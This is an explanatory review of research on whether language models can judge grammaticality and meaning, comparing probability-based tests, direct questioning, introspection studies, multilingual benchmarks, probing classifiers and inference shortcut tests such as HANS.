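Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reused the same sentences. They wrote a partner for each one to make a minimal pair, then compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. The GPT-3 models scored at or near 100% on every construction except clauses nested inside clauses, where people had also scored below chance (47.1%). The more probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people had accepted it, with a correlation of about 0.7 for both models.

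They also questioned some of the gold answers. One group of "ungrammatical" sentences used "themselves" for a single person, as when a foreman "presumably saved themselves". Some participants rejected these sentences, while others accepted every one, which looks like a real difference between speakers. 43% of participants also accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had marked as wrong. A model's "yes" to such sentences isn't clearly wrong.

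The task had also differed slightly, since people had to choose between two keys while the models could give any reply. Hu and colleagues therefore reran the test with the wording that people had seen, which asked for C (correct) or N (not correct). The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both GPT-3 versions still scored near chance, even though text-davinci-003 no longer favoured "yes". The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants.

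Leivada and colleagues replied in the same journal, objecting that people don't need pairs of sentences and reporting that they found no probability cut-off that worked well for single sentences. They later described a "human-like paradox" in which supporters call the models human-like because their probabilities match human judgments, then declare a task that works well for humans unsuitable for models. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) continued the argument.

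The two teams' results are more compatible than their papers' titles suggest. Hu and colleagues make a good case that GPT-3 had learned most of these rules. But their own rerun confirms that GPT-3 did little better than chance when asked whether a sentence was grammatical.

A follow-up, *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024), tested newer chatbots on four of the eight points, chosen because earlier models had done badly on them. In September 2023, ChatGPT-4 answered 80.3% correctly, compared with 76.1% for people. It accepted 93.5% of the grammatical sentences, which implies that it rejected about 67% of the ungrammatical ones. People did better on the ungrammatical sentences. ChatGPT-4 was also less consistent. Its answer differed from its previous answer to the same sentence 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% for people. If only the majority answer for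 each sentence counts, ChatGPT-4 and people didn't differ significantly. Google's Bard and the older ChatGPT-3.5 did much worse than ChatGPT-4.

The sentences had been online for months by then, and Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT-4 may have been exposed to them. The set also still included the disputed "themselves" sentences, marked as ungrammatical. The exchange covers only models from 2022 and 2023, several generations behind the chatbots of late 2026, so it is better evidence about how to run such a test than about what a chatbot can do today.

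### What a question tests besides grammar

Hu's reanalysis builds on an argument from Hu and Levy's 2023 paper, *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models' linguistic generalizations*, which compared the probabilities models assign to words with the answers they give to questions. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model assigns a probability to "is" and a probability to "are" as the next word. A researcher can also quote the same words in a question that asks which word is most likely to come next. If the model's answers matched its own predictions, "is" and "are" would have the same probabilities in both cases. Training doesn't guarantee this, since the model also has to interpret the question and reply in the right form.

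Hu and Levy tested six models, three from Google with at most 3 billion parameters and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models had to predict words, judge which word was more plausible, judge single sentences and choose between two sentences. Measuring the models' probabilities generally gave results as good as or better than asking them questions. Models also did better comparing two sentences than judging one. The less a question resembled plain text prediction, the less the answers matched the probabilities.

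They concluded that a wrong answer to a question can't prove that a model lacks a rule, which seems right. Lupyan gives a similar example from writing. In his informal tests, base models could write an implausible sentence on request, such as one about a cat barking at a dog, but struggled to write an ungrammatical one. GPT-5, a chat model, wrote grammatical nonsense as well as adults do. But a wrong answer still misinforms a learner of English, even if the model has the rule.

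### Whether answers draw on the model's own probabilities

When a speaker says that a sentence sounds wrong, linguists take this as a report of the speaker's own reaction. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether a model's answer is the same kind of report. They used 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, 670 sentence pairs from BLiMP and 378 pairs that linguists had published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. For each pair, they compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences and then asked about the sentences with eight different prompts. Some prompts showed both sentences and asked which was better, and others asked about one sentence at a time. They ran the prompts that showed both sentences in both orders and averaged the results, because models can favour whichever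 option comes first.

All the models beat chance with both methods, and most were accurate with both. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when tested on probabilities, which agrees with what Hu and Levy found. Larger models did better when asked, which is good news for users, since the chatbots most people use are presumably large.

Yet the two methods often disagreed about which pairs the model got right. Song and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

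κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the methods give the same verdict, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each picks the right sentence. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Across models and prompts, κ was around 0.25.

Suppose each method is right on 90% of pairs. They would then match by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. A κ of 0.25 would mean they match on 86.5%, but only about a third of the pairs that one method gets wrong would also be wrong under the other. A model's results on one kind of test are therefore a weak guide to which sentences it will get wrong on the other.

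Even a weak match between a model's answers and its probabilities could reflect some self-knowledge. If model A can look up its own preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin, model B. The comparison needs a near-twin because any two good models will agree on a lot by both being right. Song and colleagues compared closely related models, including copies of the same model trained from different random starting numbers. They left out sentence pairs on which the models and methods were almost unanimous, and used the remaining 294 to compare the strength of each preference as well as its direction.

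A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of nearly identical models. The correlation never rose above 0.25, even within a single model, and was noticeably lower only between unrelated models, by about 0.03. After Song and colleagues adjusted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's answers had no advantage in predicting its own probabilities. They found the same result when they analysed the largest models separately, and in a simpler experiment where models chose the better next word in Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

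This is a null result for open models from 2024, and Song and colleagues grant that larger commercial models might behave differently. In the models tested, answers about grammar came from something other than the preferences that guide their writing, so a chatbot's reply that a sentence "sounds odd" should not be read as the equivalent of a native speaker's intuition. The answers were often right, so the models do have knowledge of grammar to draw on when asked, but it needs to be tested separately from those preferences.

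### Chat models in 101 languages

All of that was in English. Chen and Jumelet (October 2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison to the 101 languages of MultiBLiMP, which tests only agreement. They tested six families of open models and scored each in several ways. In one, they showed the model both sentences, asked in English which was correct in the language being tested, and allowed only "1" or "2" as a reply. The table gives the results for the chat version of the largest model they tested in each family. Guessing would score 50%.

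| Chat model | Scored by probability | Asked to choose | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 79.2% | 57.3% | 21.9 |
| TinyAya (3.35 billion) | 74.6% | 54.8% | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 (30 billion) | 78.1% | 68.7% | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35 billion) | 82.4% | 80.5% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6.2 |

Chen and Jumelet call the difference the "inarticulate gap", meaning grammatical knowledge that a chat model has but fails to express when asked. The name suits Llama 3 and TinyAya, at the top of the table, which answer at close to chance when asked although their probabilities favour the right sentence at least three times in four. Gemma 4 does better when asked, so the name suits it poorly.

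Gemma 4's negative gap comes mostly from a drop in its probability score, which was 85.6% for the base version and fell by more than nine points after post-training. Its score when asked fell much less, from 84.4% to 82.3%. Chen and Jumelet describe the drop in probability scores as a loss of grammatical competence. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test that varies how rare the words in a pair are, also found that post-training consistently lowered probability scores, but that asking could bring out knowledge the probabilities missed. It suggests that, after post-training, the probability of a bare sentence partly reflects what a dialogue should look like. A chat model would rarely open its turn with "Many details remain to be worked out", so the probability of that sentence may have become a worse measure of what the model has learned. If so, probability tests underrate modern chat models, and asking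 is the fairer test.

Accuracy varies far more between languages than between methods. When asked directly, Gemma 3 scored about 91% in the seven languages with the most text on the web and about 57% in the 36 with the least. Its probabilities scored 62% in those 36 languages, so the gap between the two methods was small only because the model had little knowledge that asking could miss.

Chen and Jumelet found that low-resource languages gained most when a short cue in that language came before the sentence, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" ("This is a sentence in German"). But they used the cue to improve the probabilities, so the result doesn't show that a user will get a better answer by asking in Faroese. They also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some of the models can do before replying, and they say its effect on such judgments is still an open question.

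### Linguists' own examples

Agreement is one of the easier parts of grammar, and the sentences that linguists argue about are a harder test for models. In 2013, Sprouse and colleagues collected 150 grammatical contrasts from papers in *Linguistic Inquiry*, wrote more examples of each and had ordinary speakers judge them. Two turned out to be duplicates, which left 148.

Qiu, Duan and Cai (2025) tested ChatGPT on all 148 in three ways. It rated sentences against a reference sentence, rated them on a seven-point scale, and chose the better of two sentences. According to the abstract in Language Log's *Grammatical intuition of ChatGPT*, its judgments agreed with those of linguists 73% to 95% of the time, depending on the analysis, with an overall estimate of 89%. A reader commented there that the paper identifies the model only as the "Feb 13" version, without a year. *Linguistically-Informed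 Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm* (Liu and Reiter, 2026) identifies it as ChatGPT-3.5 and reports that it did notably worse at choosing between two sentences.

Liu and Reiter repeated the choice task with five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model 1,184 sentence pairs, 50 times each. People had picked the sentence that linguists prefer about 93% of the time, and most of the models did so more often. Claude's rate was often close to 100%. The models did worst on binding, the rules about who "herself" or "him" can refer to, while people did worst on ellipsis, where a speaker leaves words out. Models and people also differed on words such as "every" and "most".

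Claude had some of the highest scores, but its pattern of results across areas of grammar was the furthest from the human one, and Llama 4 Maverick's was the closest. That makes Llama better suited to simulating human participants and Claude to giving the linguists' answer. These sentences have been in print for years, though, so some of them may have been in the models' training data along with the linguists' judgments.

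Changing the prompt made little difference in Liu and Reiter's tests. They told the models to act as a linguist or as an ordinary participant, with long or short instructions, and the correlation with human judgments changed by less than 0.10 within any model. Hu and colleagues had found a large effect of wording in 2024, but they tested single sentences. A bias towards "yes" can't affect a choice between two sentences, so forced-choice scores don't show whether models still have that bias.

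Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, picked constructions that linguists use as evidence for hidden structure, such as the parasitic gap. In "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?", "which organization" belongs in two gaps, after "to" and after "in". English allows the second gap only because the first is there. If "it" fills the first gap, the sentence is ungrammatical: "Which organization did you donate money to it because you believed in?"

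GPT-4 and Llama 3 rated the sentences in 80 sets, in English and Norwegian, from 1 to 5. Johnsen scored the ratings against expected values of 5 for grammatical sentences and 1 for ungrammatical ones. GPT-4 scored 100% on English parasitic gaps. It scored 83% in English and 29% in Norwegian on questions that take the same phrase out of two joined clauses ("Which book did John read and Mary review?").

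The parasitic-gap result is impressive because such sentences are rare and the neighbouring words give little help. Some of the other material is less convincing. To test whether models can identify which verb moves to the front of a question, Johnsen contrasts "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" with "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" A model could reject the second sentence just because of the stray "had". "Is the boy who crying will go outside?" would be a harder test. Johnsen also gives two different figures for GPT-4 on the Norwegian questions, 78% and 100%.

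Newer models handle plain errors in English well. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a study of models as language teachers, scored six of them on 39 grammar points. GPT-5 got all 39, and the other five, which ranged from the 2024 model GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, got 38 each. The misses were defensible alternatives, such as "The researcher" for "A researcher". The test was too easy to rank the models, but it suggests that the near-chance results of 2022 are a poor guide to what a learner gets now. The study also found that, with a limit of 1,500 tokens per reply, GPT-5 returned nothing for 15 of 20 sentences because it had used all the tokens on hidden reasoning.

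### Textbook norms and real speakers

The correct answer is harder to determine when speakers of a language disagree. "Grammatically correct" can mean what the textbook allows or what people say, and linguists care about the latter. Researchers therefore often tell speakers to judge sentences by how they use the language and to ignore what they learned at school. Dentella and colleagues did not include this instruction in their test question. They note that someone who follows traditional rules could answer "no" to one of their grammatical sentences because it uses "who" instead of "whom".

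Models seem to favour textbook grammar. In *Almost native (?)* (Catasso, 2026), 200 native speakers and five chatbots, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek, rated 150 German sentences in context on a five-point scale. The sentences included clearly right ones, clearly wrong ones, and regional and social variants. The chatbots agreed well with speakers on the clear cases. On the variants, they relied on prescriptive rules and gave more categorical ratings than people did, even though the scale allowed intermediate ratings. The published summary gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

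Training data probably explains much of this. Models learn mostly from standard varieties, and *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) describes how developers' filters make the imbalance worse. In a 2022 study by Gururangan and colleagues, automatic quality filters were more likely to class text in non-standard varieties as low-quality, which removes it from the training data. Models can also favor a bigger standard variety over a smaller one, even when the smaller one is well documented. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) cites a complaint that ChatGPT often returns to American norms after a user asks for Standard British English.

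A "no" from a chatbot may mean only that a sentence isn't standard. That may be the right answer for a student writing an essay, but it is the wrong one for a linguist describing a dialect, or for a speaker of that dialect who wonders whether the way their family talks follows rules.

A single gold answer hides disagreement among speakers. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) instead uses a pair's "support", the share of judges who choose the intended sentence. It draws on 348 BLiMP pairs with about 20 judges each and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 each. Checking labels by hand is slow and expensive, so test writers are tempted to have models do it. The paper warns that these models would be the same kind of system as the ones being tested. If the checkers also favour textbook forms, pairs from everyday speech would presumably be among the first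 they reject.

### Human tests and correct answers

Most researchers so far treat a grammaticality test as evidence of what a model has learned about language. Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, think this is a mistake. Linguists designed judgment tests to study human competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of the language, as distinct from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Callegari and Simonsen argue that models acquire language by different means and have no competence in the human sense, so these tests can't measure competence in models. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, but we can't infer from this that aeroplanes have muscles. They accept tests of models' performance. *Stop evaluating AI with human tests, develop principled, AI-specific tests instead* makes a similar argument about intelligence and personality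 tests, which psychologists have calibrated only on people.

If they are right, both sides of the 2023–24 exchange overreached, since GPT-4's good score wouldn't show that it has "human-like" grammar and text-davinci-003's bad score wouldn't show that it lacks grammar. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against dismissing an ability because a model doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way. It adds that comparisons between people and models are often lopsided, because people get instructions and practice trials while models often get a bare question. Even if models have no competence "in the human sense", they may have some other stable knowledge of grammar, and whether they do is an empirical question.

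People who ask a chatbot about a sentence can mostly ignore this dispute, since a learner, for example, needs only a correct answer. But if the model lacks competence, they lose a reason to generalise from its correct answers. A Norwegian linguist who handles parasitic gaps without trouble will almost certainly cope with joined clauses in Norwegian too, because judging both uses the same knowledge of Norwegian. GPT-4 made no mistakes on English parasitic gaps but got most of the Norwegian joined clauses wrong. A model's good record on one kind of sentence is a reason to trust it only on that kind of sentence, in that language.

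## Looking for grammaticality inside the model

A model's probabilities and its answers are both outputs, and they often differ on which sentences the model gets right. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine the computation that produces these outputs. For each token in a sentence, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations, often a few thousand of them. The activations at the final full stop can reflect the whole sentence. If the model separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that its probabilities don't clearly show, the separation might be visible in those activations.

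The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. In *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara use the example "The cat that chased the dogs is sleeping". A researcher records the activations for many such sentences, trains the probe on some of them to predict whether the verb agrees with its subject, and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well even when a noun like "dogs" stands next to the verb, the activations contain information about agreement.

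For grammaticality, the labels are "grammatical" and "ungrammatical", and the probe usually computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The h's are the activations. Training sets the weights w and the constant b but doesn't change the language model. A positive score means "grammatical".

### How a probe can be right for the wrong reason

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task by itself and reveal little about the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check for this. Hewitt and Liang gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels, which it could do only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. In one comparison, a probe on a layer of ELMo, an early language model, identified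 parts of speech about as accurately as a probe on random representations, and the two differed clearly only in selectivity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) warns that complex probes may score well by memorising surface patterns, which is a reason to keep probes simple.

A probe can also pick up something that only correlates with grammaticality, such as probability, since ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable. Researchers can test for this by training the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that relying on probability would give the wrong answers. The probe might also have learned the quirks of one sentence template, in which case it should fail on errors of a different kind. Testing it on another language is stricter, because hardly any of the words are the same.

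### Probes trained on damaged sentences

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, built their training data from published text rather than linguists' examples. They took 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and Project Gutenberg books and damaged each one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. For example, "They allowed this country to be credible" became "They allowed to be credible". The labels are slightly noisy, since Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 6% of a sample of damaged sentences acceptable.

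They trained probes on six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, and tested them on existing benchmarks, where few of the errors look like randomly damaged text. The table gives the range across the six models, including the 95% confidence intervals. For single sentences, the figure is again how often a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, where guessing would give 0.5.

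| Test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, choosing within pairs | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, single sentences | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, 10,657 single sentences | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, 2,412 single sentences | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe's advantage is generally larger on single sentences, where critics had found probabilities inadequate. Even so, the best probe gets about a fifth of the random comparisons on BLiMP wrong. The probe did better than probability in all six models on pairs with words like "ever", but worse in all six on ellipsis.

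Damaging a sentence also makes it less probable, so the probe could have learned to detect low probability. Wang and colleagues give several reasons to think it didn't. Probe scores and string probabilities correlated at only 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and test, which they describe as weak in the abstract and moderate in the main text. Giving the probe the string probability as an extra input brought no consistent improvement. The probe was also much worse than string probability at preferring plausible sentences, such as "The actor won the award" over "The actor won the battle", as a detector of grammar should be, because both sentences are grammatical. A separate probe trained to predict string probability explained 51% to 73% of its variation, so the activations do contain a lot of information about probability, but the grammaticality probe seems to rely mostly on something else.

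Wang and colleagues then tested the English-trained probes on other languages, using the same score for single sentences. The table shows results for the smallest and largest of the four models they tested.

| Model and method | Swedish | Dutch | Italian | Russian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), probability | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), probe | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
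| Gemma 2 (9 billion), probability | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion), probe | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

In Gemma 2, some of what the probe learned from damaged English clearly applies to Japanese and Chinese. In the small Llama model, hardly anything carries over except to Swedish and Russian, and the Russian gain is mostly due to how badly probability did. On Dutch minimal pairs, probability outperformed the probe in all four models. Probes trained on the other languages transferred poorly, scoring 0.49 to 0.60, though Wang and colleagues tested this only in the small Llama model.

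### Is grammaticality a single direction?

Activations can be treated as coordinates, so that each sentence is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, asked whether a single direction in this space separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They averaged the activations of the grammatical sentences (μ₁) and of the ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and subtracted:

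θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its activations, after centring, point towards θ rather than away from it. Because the probe fits only the two averages, it has little capacity to learn the task by itself.

The study covered 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. A probe counted as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. A probe with θ computed from journal and textbook examples succeeded on 13% of BLiMP's 67 sets in the smallest model and 94% in the largest. Successful probes were not always very accurate. In the five models with the strongest signals, they averaged 66.6% accuracy on English, where guessing gives 50%.

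Li and Kim's controls are the most thorough of the 2026 studies:

- **Position:** They used existing annotations, available for 40 of BLiMP's 67 sets, that mark the word at which a sentence becomes ungrammatical. Probes worked at that word and at the end of the sentence, but not at the word before the error.
- **New phenomena:** Probes trained on one kind of error often worked on others. Leaving out tests on the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average at the end of the sentence, although accuracy was higher within a phenomenon.
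- **Probability:** Li and Kim trained probes on the least probable grammatical sentences and the most probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.
- **Plausibility and truth:** Grammaticality probes succeeded on only 11% of tests of properties such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56% of grammar tests. Removing the part of θ that grammaticality shared with those properties made almost no difference.
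- **New languages:** In the Llama models, probes trained on English did nearly as well on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin as probes trained on those languages. In OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B, they did much worse.

The probability result is stronger evidence than Wang and colleagues' low correlations, because a probe that relied on probability should have failed outright. The two studies make a good case that larger models encode something like general grammaticality. The evidence for a direction shared between languages is weaker because it varies so much between models.

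The studies differ on whether probes beat probabilities. Wang and colleagues' probes did better on BLiMP pairs in all six models, while Li and Kim's ranged from 13.4 points worse in small models to 6.9 points better in large ones. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. Li and Kim always used the last layer, while Wang and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, usually one near the middle. A low probe score can therefore result from the choice of layer or probe, and doesn't prove that a model lacks the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

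### Searching for a violation detector

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked more specifically for parts of a model that become active when a sentence breaks a rule and thereby make the sentence less probable. Such parts would be the model's counterpart to the variable for slips in Hu and colleagues' theory of string probability.

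They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing. For each of 13 BLiMP phenomena, in six models from GPT-2 to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, they found the features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences, set them to zero and recomputed the probabilities. Real violation detectors should meet three conditions:

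- Removing them makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, by more than removing random features does.
- Grammatical sentences barely change.
- The removal favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones.

Depending on the model, between 6 and 13 phenomena met the first condition with statistical significance. Only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, significantly met all three conditions in the same layer, and no feature worked for all the phenomena. Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 is a typical failure. Removing the 15 chosen features raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23, so the features seem to affect how probable a sentence is in general.

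The last condition is stricter than it sounds, because Hardy and Padó's formula compares the two sentences' probabilities after the removal, not how much each one changed. Agreement failed this condition because the grammatical sentences were still more probable, even though the ungrammatical ones had gained slightly more. The removals also often changed grammatical sentences, which is better evidence against detectors.

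These results are compatible with the successful probes, because a probe can add up small contributions from thousands of activations, while Hardy and Padó could find the information only if it was concentrated in a few features. They suggest that it may be spread over several layers, or that the autoencoders may have merged it into other features. Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since probes that used small random subsets of the activations still detected grammaticality to some extent.

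In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed a larger part of the model, the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon. This lowered BLiMP accuracy by about 21% in Gemma and 13% in Mistral, far more than removing a random 1% did. Some parts of a model therefore matter much more than others for choosing the grammatical sentence. But a fall in accuracy is easier to produce than the selective effect Hardy and Padó required, so this doesn't show that the units detect violations.

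### Form and meaning

In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024, published in 2025), He, Nie and colleagues used probes to compare how models represent the form and meaning of sentences. For form, they used grammatical minimal pairs in English, Chinese and German. For meaning, they used pairs of grammatical sentences in which only one was true, such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture". They tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

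The probes scored 97% on syntax, while the models themselves scored 56.1% when asked which sentence was better. Scores were lower for meaning than for form in all six models, and the probes did best on meaning at later layers than on form. Chat training hardly changed the probe scores but considerably improved the models' answers about form. This suggests that post-training mainly helps a model report distinctions it already encodes.

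The 97% is probably too high. He et al. trained and tested their probes on sentences from the same benchmarks, so a probe could learn the quirks of a template. They corrected for chance success by training probes on random vectors, one per sentence, and lowering the real score if those probes beat 50%. But random vectors contain no information about a sentence's words, so this correction can't detect shortcuts based on wording. At least one task had such a shortcut. In Llama 2, a probe could solve the ellipsis task from the activations before the first layer, where each word's activations contain nothing about the rest of the sentence.

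He and colleagues also contrast the models with children, who grasp concepts before grammar. But their evidence is about which layers encode form and meaning, and the order of the layers doesn't show the order in which a model learns. The meaning pairs also test factual knowledge about objects such as whisks and cups, so low scores may reflect missing facts rather than a poor grasp of sentence meaning.

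### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but the model may never use it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues removed information from a model and checked whether its predictions got worse. They found that probes could be very accurate on properties that mattered little to the predictions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full test for whether a model uses the information. The information must be present, and removing it must hurt next-word prediction more than removing the same amount of random information does. Adding it back must then roughly restore performance.

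Rocchetti and Ferrara describe a related experiment on agreement. Researchers shift the activations for "cat" in "The cat that chased the dog" towards those typical of plural nouns. If the model's prediction then changes from "is" to "are", the model was using the noun's number to choose the verb.

A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to the model's behavior. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover sentence structure from the activations of 32 models and found no significant relationship overall between the probes' accuracy and the models' BLiMP scores. On some of the hardest pairs, they compared whether the probe had found the crucial link, such as the one between subject and verb, with whether the model passed the pair. The two results agreed only 40% to 60% of the time. The accuracy of a control probe trained on word meanings, with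 no information about syntax, was highly correlated with the models' scores on irregular word forms.

Even the direction that best detects a property may not be the best one for changing what a model does. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models, and found that the best direction for detection wasn't the best for steering in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and property. They didn't test grammaticality, but the same might be true of Li and Kim's direction.

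Probes can therefore show that a model encodes a distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but not that its answers draw on that distinction. The 2026 studies largely show that models with a billion or more parameters encode it. Wang and colleagues also gave their six models a few worked examples and then asked them about single sentences. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers on every dataset. The models evidently encoded more than their answers showed, which fits the weak agreement between answers and probabilities that Song and colleagues found. But these were base models, which handle questions badly, and Li and Kim deliberately left out chat models.

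A direct test would remove the probe's grammaticality direction from a chat model and then ask the model whether sentences are grammatical. If removing that direction made the answers much worse than removing a random one, the answers must have depended on it. None of the three 2026 studies ran this test, so a good probe result for a model isn't yet a reason to trust the model's answers.

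## Testing answers about meaning

Meaning is harder to test than form. To test agreement, a researcher can replace "are" with "is" and check whether the model notices. A sentence rarely contains a wrong meaning that a model could spot in the same way, so the researcher has to ask a question about the sentence, or offer a paraphrase or a description of a situation and ask whether it fits. Many sentences also have more than one meaning. And a model can get the right answer from general knowledge, without analysing the sentence. For example, it can guess who operated on whom just from the words "surgeon", "patient" and "operated".

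"Every student didn't pass" has two readings. In logical notation, where ∀x means "for every x" and ¬ means "not", they are:

- No student passed: ∀x (student(x) → ¬passed(x))
- Not every student passed: ¬∀x (student(x) → passed(x))

Linguists call this a difference in scope, the part of the sentence that a word like "every" or "not" applies to. Suppose that 18 of 30 students passed. Then "not every student passed" is true and "no student passed" is false, so a model that calls the original sentence true has presumably used the "not every" reading. If all 30 failed, both readings are true, and a tester can't tell from the model's answer which one it used. The "no student" reading is never true unless the "not every" reading is too, so a tester has to detect it by checking whether the model calls the sentence false when only some students passed.

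### Does one sentence follow from another?

A widely used design, natural language inference, gives a model a premise and a conclusion. The model has to say whether the premise entails the conclusion (the conclusion must be true if the premise is), contradicts it or leaves it open. By 2019, models did well on such tests. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that the models were just checking whether the conclusion reused words from the premise. They built a test called HANS, with 30,000 pairs generated from templates, in which this kind of guessing is right half the time and wrong the other half. It targets three shortcuts:

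| Shortcut: accept any conclusion that… | Premise | Conclusion that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| copies an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| copies a complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

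McCoy and his co-authors tested four models trained for the task on MNLI, a collection of about 390,000 labelled pairs. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the four models mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowdworkers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists scored 97%.

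The models had probably picked up the habit from their training data. MNLI contained 2,158 pairs in which word overlap went with entailment and only 261 in which it didn't. BERT had done well on earlier tests of agreement, which require telling subjects from objects, so it very likely had the information it needed but hadn't learned to use it for inference. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. But when the added pairs left out true conclusions from passive sentences, BERT scored 0% on pairs of that kind, perhaps because it had learned that nothing follows from a passive.

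These results are old, and they concern models trained specifically on inference pairs. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) still describes models trained on MNLI as prone to confusing overlap with entailment. A June 2026 review, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), concludes that models remain well short of people on inference across varied subjects, but it relies on results from BERT and Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Neither paper is a good guide to how a chatbot of late 2026 would do on HANS. The best recent evidence on the simplest of the three shortcuts, ignoring who did what to whom, comes from a different kind of test.

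### Who did what to whom

In a comprehension test, the model reads a short text and answers a question about it. For *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024), Dentella, Günther and colleagues used items like "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and then asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. The right answer is yes. They chose common words and constructions, asked seven chat models each question three times, and allowed either a one-word or a longer reply. Four hundred people answered the same questions.

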